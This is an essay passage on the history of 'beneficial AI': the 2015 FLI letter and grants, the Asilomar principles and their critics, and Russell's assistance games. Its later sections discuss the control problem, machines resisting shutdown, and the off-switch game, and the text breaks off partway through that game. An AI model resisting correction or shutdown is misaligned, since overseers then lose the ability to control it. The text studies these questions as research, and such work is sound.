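Russell and colleagues also cited a precedent within the profession, the AAAI's 2008–09 Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, chaired by Horvitz and Selman. They quoted the panel's subgroup on pace, concerns and control, which had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Its members nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

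Quoting the sceptical panel shows that a respected body had already considered the question, and it allows a reader to support the research while doubting that superintelligence will ever arrive. Horvitz and Selman had also helped to organise the San Juan meeting, and they were the third and fourth names on the letter. The panel had endorsed less than Russell and colleagues proposed, though. It wanted to verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is a much more modest aim than having machines learn human values.

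Anders Sandberg (2015), a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who signed the letter, asked in *Artificial intelligence* who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial. He answered that researchers usually aim to make systems better at a task such as translation or driving, which is different from aiming for a good effect on the world. He believed the most serious risks would come from very smart future systems, but thought the letter made sense "even if one doesn't worry about superintelligence or existential risk".

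The wording had less effect on journalists. Tegmark complained that within a day the media had described the letter as "apocalyptic" and as a warning of a robot uprising. The trade publication CIO, in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase the letter does not contain.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

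On 15 January Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. In a statement reprinted in Siegel's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said that leading AI researchers were saying "AI safety is important" and that he was therefore supporting research to keep AI "beneficial for humanity". He used both names in two sentences and evidently saw no difference between them. The Russian news agency Sputnik then replaced "beneficial" with "friendly", the word the institute had left out, in the headline of Energy Daily's *Musk donates $10M to keep Artificial Intelligence friendly* (2015), presumably in the everyday sense.

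The institute invited proposals, and about 300 researchers and teams asked for a total of $105 million. Dewey helped to run the competition. On 1 July, the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). It planned to spend the remaining $4 million of the programme later, on whichever areas looked most promising. Musk's contribution to the first round was limited to $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover.

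The institute also posted the announcement under another heading, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It was already using "AI safety" as the name of the field that would keep AI beneficial.

The annual report gives the title and size of every grant, which shows what "beneficial" covered in practice. The table groups the grants based on their titles and, where helpful, their summaries. Like the agenda, it counts research on learning human values as long-term. Several projects could go in more than one row.

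| Subject | Grants | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term: smarter-than-human AI, and machines that learn human values | 10 | $2.70 million | Bostrom's research centre; Russell on value alignment; MIRI on "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests" |
| Near-term: making AI systems reliable, secure, explicable or ethical | 16 | $2.61 million | Dietterich on detecting anomalies; Manuela Veloso on systems that explain their decisions |
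| Near-term: law, weapons, the economy and professional ethics | 7 | $0.90 million | Heather Roff on human control of weapons; Michael Webb on the transition to an AI economy |
| Hard to place | 4 | $0.49 million | Training in rationality for AI researchers |

The listed grants add up to about $6.7 million, a little less than the institute's stated total of $7.1 million. Near-term projects received 23 of the 37 grants and just over half the money. Long-term work received about 40 per cent of the money, but more than half of that was a single $1.5 million grant for a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Without the centre, the long-term share drops to less than a quarter.

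Descriptions of the centre could shift in emphasis with the audience. The institute's announcement called it a centre "for studying AI-relevant policy". The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) focused on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines.

MIRI received $250,000, more than most of the university projects, for a proposal whose title openly mentioned superintelligence. The new vocabulary did not, then, exclude the people who had used the old one. Open Philanthropy thought that the reviewers had judged proposals on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. It also reported that some applicants had been unsure what kinds of research were eligible, which it thought partly natural for so new a topic. The broad name "robust and beneficial" cannot have made eligibility clearer.

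By the end of the year the institute was calling the letter the "Beneficial AI Open Letter", without "robust". It also wrote that a "beneficial AI movement" had gone mainstream, and it planned a similar programme for "beneficial biotechnology", a field where the word "Friendly" would hardly have fit.

### Baum on persuading AI researchers

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, received $100,000 in the 2015 round to model how people might build superintelligence. He also asked how to persuade AI developers to care about effects on society. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) used "beneficial AI" as shorthand for AI that is designed to be safe and good for society, in the near or long term.

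Baum distinguished between extrinsic measures, such as laws and financial incentives, and intrinsic measures, which make researchers want to choose beneficial designs. He thought earlier writers had concentrated on extrinsic measures, and argued that the success of such measures often depends on how people feel about them. Dog owners mostly obey laws that require them to clean up after their dogs, even though police rarely enforce these laws. But a ban on burning the American flag might lead more people to burn flags as a protest against censorship.

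A message about beneficial AI therefore has to suit the people who build AI. Baum recommended messengers whom researchers respect, messages framed to make beneficial AI appealing, and social norms within the profession. The 2015 letter was written before Baum's paper but closely fits this advice. The first signatories listed are leaders in the field, the letter opens with the field's successes, and the agenda describes benefiting society as a professional duty.

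His evidence is indirect, because he found little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI and drew on other subjects, such as environmental protection. He did not show that AI researchers respond better to "beneficial" than to "safe" or "Friendly". He also suggested attaching a stigma to AI that is not beneficial, which conflicts with the letter's approach. Researchers who felt stigmatised might well have revived the complaint that the whole movement was anti-AI.

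### What so wide a word leaves out

Nearly everyone could accept the word "beneficial", so people with different beliefs could use it. The organisers had called their session on the intelligence explosion "science or fiction?", and people who gave either answer could sign the letter. Two prominent supporters described the outlook differently. Tegmark wrote that most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds above 50 per cent that machines would match people at all cognitive tasks "during our lifetime". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER, reassured readers that human-level AI was at least decades away, and added in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that it might take centuries. Both could be right, but Tegmark's account makes the problem sound much more urgent.

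Members of LessWrong had complained that "Friendly AI" shifted between a broad meaning and a narrow one. "Beneficial AI" has a milder version of the same weakness. Someone who hears that a project will keep AI beneficial cannot tell whether it concerns job losses or human survival, and people who support one kind of work may find that they have endorsed the other.

The complaint is fair to the letter but less fair to the agenda, in which Russell and colleagues put short-term and long-term research in separate sections and reported the AAAI panel's doubts. Anyone who read the agenda would have known about the disagreement, but far more people probably read the letter.

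Sandberg, writing in January 2015, saw no big split between AI researchers and people working on AI safety, but he suspected a bigger gap between theorists of remote problems and people working on present ones. Three years later, in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described AI experts as divided between "presentists" and "futurists", each calling for attention to their own part of the subject. He thought this was the wrong thing to argue about and proposed that they reconcile around their common interest in AI.

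## The Asilomar meeting of 2017 and its principles

Two years after San Juan, the Future of Life Institute held a second AI conference and for the first time put "beneficial" in the official title. Recipients of the 2015 grants met from 3 to 5 January 2017 to report on their projects, and the main conference followed, ending on 8 January (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). In the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), the organisers called it their "second Beneficial AI Conference", retroactively applying the name to the San Juan meeting. They called their next conference, in Puerto Rico in 2019, "Beneficial AGI 2019".

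Conn listed just over 150 participants, including LeCun, Bengio, Musk, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, Google co-founder Larry Page, psychologist Daniel Kahneman and American Civil Liberties Union head Anthony Romero. Yudkowsky, Ord and Soares also attended. At the grantees' workshop, Yudkowsky sat on a "red-team" panel about what could go wrong with AGI.

### The choice of Asilomar

Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, hosted a meeting in February 1975 on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Blue and Hogan (2024) recount the meeting's history in *Getting democracy wrong*. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg had called for a voluntary halt to this research until people understood its hazards better. About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, then met at Asilomar to agree on conditions for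 resuming it. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. "Asilomar" has since become shorthand for scientists who regulate themselves responsibly.

Conn did not mention the 1975 meeting, so we can only infer that the organisers chose the place for its history. That history suited the institute's approach because it presented AI researchers as professionals who act before anyone forces them to. But the biologists had already stopped work and needed rules before they could resume, while the AI researchers agreed to voluntary principles without having stopped any work.

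### The programme and the mood

The main conference had sessions on the economy, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law and ethics. The organisers again asked whether superintelligence was "science or fiction". In San Juan they had also asked whether "friendly AI" was possible, but in 2017 they asked what people could do to make a good outcome more likely. The closest term to "friendly" in the programme was "FrieNDA", a joking name for the promise not to publish talks without the speakers' permission.

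The blogger Scott Alexander described the conference's atmosphere in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, on Slate Star Codex. He had tried to decline the invitation because he knew nothing about programming, but the organisers reassured him that the subjects ranged from unemployment and drones to superintelligence. He came to see this range as a strategy that let researchers spend several days hearing about weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. They could then tell their friends that they had come for the other subjects and only happened to be nearby when Musk talked about superintelligence.

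Alexander thought the strategy worked. He called the conference partly "a coming-out party" for work on AI safety. One speaker was warmly received when he urged researchers to break the taboo on the topic. He told them about a young scientist who had hidden his interest from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest. Prestigious people called for an end to the taboo and were applauded in front of other prestigious people, including some public sceptics about superintelligence. Alexander wrote that everyone left believing that all the others thought the work was worthwhile, and that this belief did not depend entirely on whether they really did.

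His account is good evidence of how a broad name could work, since he watched it happen and approved of it. But he was guessing at the organisers' intentions. They could have put superintelligence among other subjects because they cared about all of them, as the range of their 2015 grants suggests.

### How the participants arrived at 23 principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers wanted to find out what vision of AI, if any, researchers shared. They began by reading reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and making a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of principles.

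Before the conference, the organisers surveyed the attendees on a draft list of principles. The attendees suggested improvements and additions, and the organisers revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, participants discussed the revised list in small groups, which improved existing principles, wrote new ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants about every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

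This procedure gave participants real influence on the wording. It also favoured wording that few people could object to, because a precise version that a fifth of the room disliked would fail while a looser one might pass. The institute's account omits the rejected versions and the votes on individual principles, so it does not show how much precision the threshold removed.

The Future of Life Institute published the final text as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), with five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Most of the ethics and values principles concern matters outside Friendly AI, such as privacy, explanations for judicial decisions, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons.

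### Friendly AI's concerns in other words

Under the first principle, the goal of AI research is to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". This was the institute's most prominent use yet of its chosen word, but the contrast is odd. Blue and Hogan objected that something undirected can still do good and something under control can still do harm. A supporter of Friendly AI could make a similar objection, since Muehlhauser and Bostrom had imagined a machine that destroys humanity to solve a mathematical problem, and that machine is directed very precisely at the wrong goal. The principle makes more sense as advice to researchers not to make machines more capable without asking what the capability is for. Sandberg had said much the same about the 2015 letter.

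The tenth principle, "Value Alignment", is closest to Yudkowsky's idea. Under it, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their "goals and behaviors" can be "assured" to match human values "throughout their operation". Yudkowsky also wanted designers to build in the right goals and make them last, and the word "assured" is close to "high-assurance", the name he preferred in 2014. However, the principle covers behaviour as well as goals, and it does not require the system to want to be good.

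The institute did not specify which values it meant. Under the second principle, funders should pay for research on questions that include "What set of values should AI be aligned with". Under the sixteenth, people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to machines. Yudkowsky had distrusted any safeguard that depends on people staying in control of something smarter than they are.

Two of the longer-term principles deal with the scenario that had worried his circle. The twenty-first calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. The twenty-second calls for "strict safety and control measures", which it does not specify, on systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth.

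The nineteenth principle, "Capability Caution", begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Sceptics could accept it without predicting superintelligence, but they had to give up the certainty that it would never come, which had been the first obstacle to any discussion of Friendly AI.

The last principle, "Common Good", is that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity, not for one state or organisation. This resembles Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, but he meant the wishes people would share if they knew more, while the principle refers to ideals they already share. The example of the ancient Greeks applies here, because many of them believed slavery was acceptable.

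The 2015 letter contained neither "risk" nor "superintelligence". The principles contain both words, along with "existential", so by 2017 the organisers were willing to ask the leaders of the profession to sign a document that raised the subject of Friendly AI. They still left out the name. This makes it less likely that they avoided "Friendly" only to avoid drawing attention to superintelligence. They may have thought the word unhelpful, or they may not have needed it, since researchers were by then used to talking about value alignment.

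### What the signatories disagreed about

The institute published doubts about the principles alongside its own account of them. Daniel Weld, whose 1994 warning about unsafe agents was quoted in the 2015 research agenda, agreed with "Capability Caution" because a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and that this distracted from bigger, more immediate problems. He was much more worried about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans, than about a system deciding to do so itself.

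Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same principle. He said that people working on AI safety should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become as capable as possible. If they turned out to be wrong, he argued, they would have lost little. Weld would have disputed this last point, since he thought that attention to superintelligence came at the expense of other work, but both men signed the principles.

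The comments on value alignment differ on whose values a machine should follow. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, said that robots will not revolt but will optimise whatever people tell them to, so people must tell them to optimise for "the world we actually want". Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, wanted to extend the principle to systems that work closely with a person who makes the final decision, and said such a system should have values "aligned to that person". The phrase "human values" covers both cases, though a machine that serves one user could act very differently from one that serves everybody.

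Others were thinking mainly of the present. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, said that armies were about to field "stupid AI" that would not be able to tell soldiers from civilians. Bengio said that making AI beneficial for everyone was "very central to the safety question", because a more equal society would have fewer people inclined to misuse it. He connected "beneficial" and "safe" through politics and economics, a connection that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had not discussed when they argued about the two words.

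### Consensus or vague wording

The 90 per cent threshold applied to each principle separately. With about 150 participants, some fifteen people could have opposed any given principle. If they were different people each time, everyone present could have rejected two of the 23 and the list would still have passed. The organisers had also invited the participants, many of them for their interest in the subject, so the votes do not show what AI researchers in general thought.

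Alexander considered most of the principles "generic platitudes". He described a lunch at which some friends rolled their eyes at the project and others became very emotional about it. A Harvard philosophy professor guided his own table to what seemed the obviously right answer, but his girlfriend told him that people at other tables did everything but hit each other. He compared this to a sensory deprivation experiment in which people start to hallucinate. He thought they were reading things into nearly empty sentences and then arguing about them.

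Patrick Lin, a philosopher who also attended, gave a more sympathetic explanation. He said that the participants were trying to set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity", which made the job much harder. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society quoted him from a Gizmodo interview in *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, a headline closer to the coverage of 2015 than to anything called "Beneficial AI".

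Some of the principles are emptier than others. Hardly anyone would oppose a "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy makers. But a government that wanted superintelligence for its own advantage could not honestly accept "Common Good", and a researcher who was sure that machines would never match people could not accept "Capability Caution". Some of the agreement was therefore real, but it was much more about which questions deserved attention than about the answers, as the comments by Weld and Yampolskiy show.

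Later summaries provide some evidence that the principles are vague, because they describe things the principles do not contain. In a 2023 analysis for a California Assembly committee, the writer said the principles were meant to ensure that people's wellbeing comes before corporate profits, but none of the 23 mentions profits. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Asilomar AI Principles* credits them with a warning against unfair bias and discrimination, which they do not mention either, although the subject was already prominent in 2017.

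### Signatures and endorsements

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The total later reached 5,720, about half the number who signed the 2015 letter. A resolution reprinted in the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) divides the signatories into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, a little under a third of the total, and 3,923 others.

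The resolution describes the 3,923 as leaders in government, industry and academia. The Future of Life Institute calls them only "others" and invites any visitor to its web page to add a name, so the larger number measures public sympathy more than expert opinion.

California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 through a resolution, *ACR 215* (2018), which the Assembly passed in June and the Senate passed unanimously in August. The resolution expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" but created no legal duties, so legislators who would have fought over a regulation could easily vote for it. The Future of Life Institute called the principles "the most widely adopted effort of their kind" in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

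### Critics outside the conference

The Federation of German Scientists, which grew out of a 1957 protest against nuclear arms, thought the principles too weak. Its *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) warned that people would probably create a general AI able to improve itself, and that such a machine might subjugate or destroy humanity without intending to. The paper argued that governments should apply the precautionary principle and put every necessary safeguard in place before anyone builds one, a standard that a voluntary commitment by researchers fell far short of.

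They also criticised the name. They thought the motto "Beneficial AI" had settled the approach in advance, and that the institute had not said how to deal with developments that benefit only some people or nobody. They asked who decides what is "good" when a technology affects everyone, including those who do not use it. They wanted the many undefined terms defined, and asked who had the right to define them. An article published the same year by FIfF, a German association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, made a similar point, that the motto had set the tone of the principles.

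The German critics' reaction is the clearest evidence from the time that the word "beneficial" had a drawback. Muehlhauser had feared that it would sound unserious to engineers, but the critics thought it sounded complacent. They overstated their case, since several principles concern weapons, catastrophe and runaway self-improvement, but they were right that the principles include no guidance on what to do about a project that turns out not to be beneficial.

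Debate over who speaks for everyone continued after the meeting. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) studied seven public statements on ethical AI, including those of OpenAI, the industry-backed Partnership on AI and the Montreal Declaration, but not the Asilomar principles. It found that the drafters presented AI as a concern of all humanity but expected a small circle of experts, mostly technical ones, to deal with it. The paper summed up this attitude as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them". It also found that the drafters treated better design as the only way forward and rarely considered not building a system.

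Much of this fits Asilomar. A group of invited guests wrote about the benefit of "all humanity", and the preamble says that AI developed under the principles "will offer amazing opportunities" for centuries. The fit is incomplete because the "Common Good" principle sets a condition for building superintelligence, which implies that people should not build it if they cannot meet that condition.

Blue and Hogan criticize the principles as a way to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, and to keep regulation in the hands of those who profit from AI. Berg had warned that self-regulation by scientists would fail once company researchers dominated a field, and AI executives and investors were prominent at the 2017 meeting. Blue and Hogan also find gaps in the text. For example, the privacy principle gives people rights over the data they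 generate but does not mention data that others collect about them.

Some of their evidence is wrong. They put the attendance at over 1,000, as Bartosch and colleagues nearly did, perhaps because they confused participants with signatories. They list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among those absent, but she is in the group photograph, and her fellow critic Kate Crawford spoke on a panel. The conference also did not deal mainly with remote dangers, since only five of the 23 principles are about longer-term issues. Alexander's account of the superintelligence session in the middle of a programme about jobs and weapons supports their argument better, because it suggests that the familiar subjects helped get people to listen to the unfamiliar one.

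Gábor Olivér (2022) doubted that the principles could work even if everyone followed them. He took their purpose to be limiting AI development to what suits human beings. He argued that technology tends towards greater autonomy, so such limits can only buy time, and that humans will also have to adapt if they want to survive. His argument assumes that this trend cannot be stopped, an assumption the drafters did not share. The drafters also proposed fewer limits than he supposed. Except for self-improving systems and superintelligence, they wanted to steer development and hardly proposed to limit it.

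The Asilomar principles call for explanations when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that this is much too narrow, because many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to notice.

The Future of Life Institute has not answered these critics individually. Its general reply to the charge of vagueness is that the principles were meant as "aspirational goals" and as material for discussion. It opened web pages for debate, and its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists interviews with fifteen researchers. In a short profile, *Asilomar AI Principles*, the institute defends invitation-only meetings by saying that experts from industry and academia can "significantly improve common understanding". That is a reason to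 hold such meetings, but it does not explain why the people invited should decide what benefits everyone else.

### The principles in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 a California legislator proposed that the state renew its endorsement of the principles. The Assembly agreed by 74 votes to none, and the resolution then went to a Senate committee, where the record in the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) ends. That year the institute also cited the principles in a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It quoted the principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources" and complained that this was not happening.

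Since then people have mostly treated the Asilomar principles as a landmark. The Rutgers glossary, on a site with a 2026 copyright notice, calls them foundational, and the Future of Life Institute still says that they guide its work. But they had 5,720 signatures in June 2023, and the institute gives the same figure on a page that also advertises an open letter from 2025.

That newer letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, has more than 106,000 signatures and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably". In 2017 the institute had asked only that superintelligence serve widely shared ideals, a principle its guests endorsed on the public's behalf.

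## Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial AI"

The Future of Life Institute used "beneficial" so broadly that thousands of people could sign its 2015 letter. Russell, whose name headed the letter, also wanted a definition narrow enough to prove theorems about. He came to define a beneficial machine as one whose actions serve people's objectives, and argued that such a machine must be unsure what those objectives are. With colleagues at Berkeley, he turned the idea into a mathematical game between a person and a robot.

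### Russell's wording from 2014 to 2019

Russell used the word "provably" before he settled on "beneficial". *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment for the website Edge, discusses what might happen if very capable machines pursue the wrong goal. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted on its website, Russell wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him infeasible and misdirected. He wanted researchers to change the field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this the "value alignment problem" and thought people would have to solve it for practical reasons even in fairly unintelligent machines.

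In the LessWrong discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, one commenter found it striking that a respectable, mainstream researcher was now saying something close to MIRI's view. Another thought MIRI should borrow the phrasing. This commenter reasoned that a company whose trading software rewrites itself would pay for proof that the new version will still try to make money, so an institute that studied how goals survive such changes would appeal to industry more than one concerned with "the friendliness of AI".

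Russell explained the phrase "provably aligned" in Quanta Magazine's interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (April 2015). He called it deliberately provocative, because proof and human values seem not to go together. He hoped to prove that a machine could learn most of people's values from their behaviour, including enough of the basic ones to keep it from doing great harm.

The phrase "provably beneficial" came into use soon afterwards. A profile by the Future of Life Institute listed value alignment and "provably beneficial AI" among the aims of the research centre that Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. In January 2017, the month of the Asilomar meeting, he used "provably beneficial AI" in the titles of two sets of slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) for a workshop and *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) for the main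 conference.

In his conference slides, Russell tried to persuade AI researchers by going through about a dozen reasons they gave for ignoring the problem. He answered the charge that people who raise it are Luddites by asking whether fusion researchers are Luddites when they point out the need for containment. He answered the worry that talking about risk would be bad for funding by listing nuclear power, genetically modified organisms, tobacco and global warming, presumably to suggest that silence about risks had served those industries badly. Yudkowsky had named nuclear power and modified crops in 2014 for nearly the opposite purpose, to explain why technophiles distrust the word "safe".

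A LessWrong writer later claimed that Russell never used "alignment" consistently, and that he called the problem "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", and finally "the problem of control". The order is roughly right, but the names did not replace one another. "Robust and beneficial" came from the title of the 2015 agenda, which covered much more than this problem. "Value alignment" was still a heading in Russell's conference slides in 2017. His early 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), kept the 2017 title, and later that year his book used "the problem of control" in its subtitle and "Provably Beneficial AI" as a chapter title.

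In the preface to *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) defined the problem of control as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". "Provably beneficial AI" was his name for the kind of machine that would solve this problem. The LessWrong writer mistook the two terms for successive names of the same thing.

Russell knew the term "Friendly AI", since his textbook discussed it, but he does not explain in any of these texts why he did not adopt it. The index of his book has no entry for "Friendly AI" or for Yudkowsky. The notes do cite several papers by MIRI's researchers, so he was not avoiding the organisation. He also explains at some length in the book why he switched from "human values" to "human preferences", which shows that he cared about connotations. This makes it a little less likely that he passed over "Friendly" without thinking about it, but it is no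 evidence of his reasons.

### Whose objectives

Russell traced the danger to the way AI researchers define intelligence. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and researchers applied the same definition to machines. But a machine has no objectives of its own, so its builders supply one and the machine optimises it. Russell called this the "standard model". Engineers who design autopilots to minimise a cost function do something similar, as do economists who design policies to maximise welfare.

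The standard model worked while machines were stupid, because people could switch a machine off, correct the objective and try again. If a machine is more capable than its makers, they may get only one attempt. Russell's present-day example was the software that chooses what people see on social media. If its objective is to maximise clicks, it can show people what they like, but it can also change them so that their clicks are easier to predict, and he thought that people with extreme views are more predictable. He blamed such software for much of the recent damage to democracies, a claim that is hard to establish. The example still shows how a machine could achieve its objective in a way nobody intended.

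He therefore changed one word in the definition. Machines are beneficial, he wrote, to the extent that their actions "can be expected to achieve our objectives", and he proposed this as a new aim for the whole field. In his 2017 slides, Russell remarked that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without adding that they don't fall down. If AI researchers took the same attitude, they wouldn't need the word "beneficial".

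Russell's sense of "beneficial" is much narrower than the Future of Life Institute's. A study of basic income could count as research on beneficial AI under the 2015 agenda, but Russell's definition applies only to machines and their actions. It also allows for bad luck, since a machine that acts sensibly on what it knows can still do harm.

Our objectives are in us, not in the machine, so the machine will always be somewhat uncertain about them. Yudkowsky had also wanted a machine that would help correct its programmers' mistakes about Friendliness. Russell's distinctive claim was that uncertainty about the objective is enough to give a machine a reason to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off.

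### The three principles

Russell summed up his approach in three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Unlike Asimov's laws, these principles are advice to researchers, and the machine does not consult them. Under the first, the machine places no value on its own survival, though it may protect itself to remain useful or to spare its owner the cost of repairs. Under the second, it does not pursue a goal single-mindedly, because it allows for the possibility that it has misunderstood. The third connects the machine to the people it serves. Russell thought it would probably be meaningless to say that a person had a preference that could never affect any choice they might make.

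Russell's 2017 slides had nearly the same list, but with "human values" in place of "human preferences". He changed the wording because people kept asking whose values he intended to put in. In ordinary speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas. He meant the word as economics and AI use it, for roughly how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise". He suggested that a machine could keep a separate and uncertain model of what each person prefers, rather than have anyone's values put in, since getting those values slightly wrong could be catastrophic.

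Preferences in this sense cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell asked readers to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life they might lead, and choosing the life they would prefer. A machine can learn preferences without copying conduct. If an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education, a machine that watches him should learn how much he cares about their education and look for a way to help that harms nobody. Russell admitted that people who actively want others to suffer are a harder case, and that a machine may need to treat them differently.

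People's preferences also conflict. Russell's provisional answer was to weigh everyone's equally, as the early utilitarians did, though he admitted that this needs many qualifications. In most of his mathematics, he avoids the question by considering one person and one robot.

### From watching people to playing a game with them

Inverse reinforcement learning goes back to a problem about insects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 1997 Russell and two colleagues, who studied fruit flies and cockroaches, thought of using it to make a simulated insect walk or fly like a real one, but they did not know what reward a cockroach is after. Russell was walking to the supermarket when he noticed how the slope and the uneven paving altered his own steps. He realised that they already had the behaviour and needed to work out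 the reward from it. Economists had been solving a similar problem since the 1970s.

The observer begins with a probability for each thing the other party might want, and revises these probabilities as it watches. Russell's examples feature a person, Harriet, and a robot, Robbie. In one, Harriet accepts the window seat an airline gives her without looking at the seat map. If she cared a lot about aisle seats, she would probably have looked, so Robbie concludes that she is more likely to be indifferent or to prefer the window. Pieter Abbeel, a colleague of Russell's, used inverse reinforcement learning to teach model helicopters aerobatics. Copying an expert pilot's control movements worked badly because conditions vary from flight to flight. Abbeel's program instead inferred the path the pilot wanted the helicopter to follow, and then flew it better than the pilot.

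The method has two limitations if the aim is to help someone. First, the robot adopts the person's goal as its own, whereas a robot that watches Harriet drink coffee should learn that she wants coffee without coming to want it itself. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. A surgeon with a student in the room explains what she is doing and points out mistakes to avoid, which she would have no reason to do if she were operating alone.

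Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell dealt with both in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Russell later renamed their model the assistance game. It has these parts:

- **Players.** A human and a robot act in the same environment, and each sees what the other does.
- **Payoff.** At every step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). It depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. Both try to make the total as large as possible, counting later rewards for somewhat less.
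- **Information.** The human knows θ. The robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

The robot has no payoff of its own, so it can gain only by serving the human, and the human has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that the best action for a person acting alone is not always the best one in the game.

Russell showed how this can happen using an example with paperclips and staples. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. To Harriet, one paperclip and one staple are together worth a dollar, but Robbie does not know how much of that dollar each is worth and thinks every split equally likely.

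Suppose a paperclip is worth 45¢ to her and a staple 55¢. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. If she does the same with Robbie, Robbie concludes that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth $49.50, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth 10¢ less, but Robbie makes 50 of each and the total is $51.

The game has one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Harriet makes two staples if she values paperclips below about 44.6¢, two paperclips if she values them above about 55.4¢, and otherwise one of each. Robbie then makes the same kind or kinds of item. Nobody programmed this signaling code. Russell wrote that Robbie never learns Harriet's exact preferences but acts as he would if he knew them. This is true except when her value for paperclips is within about a tenth of a cent of either boundary.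 He called Robbie "provably beneficial" to Harriet under the stated assumptions, including that she plays the game correctly.

### The off-switch game

The 2015 agenda had already discussed machines that resist being switched off. Russell liked to explain why they would by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He considered the off switch the core of the control problem, because people are in real trouble if they can't switch a machine off, while being able to do so may let them control it in other ways.

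In Russell's version of the game, Robbie is Harriet's assistant and is thinking of booking her an expensive hotel. He does not know how much she would like it. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. He has three options:

- He books it at once. The average value is +10.
- He switches himself off, which is worth 0.
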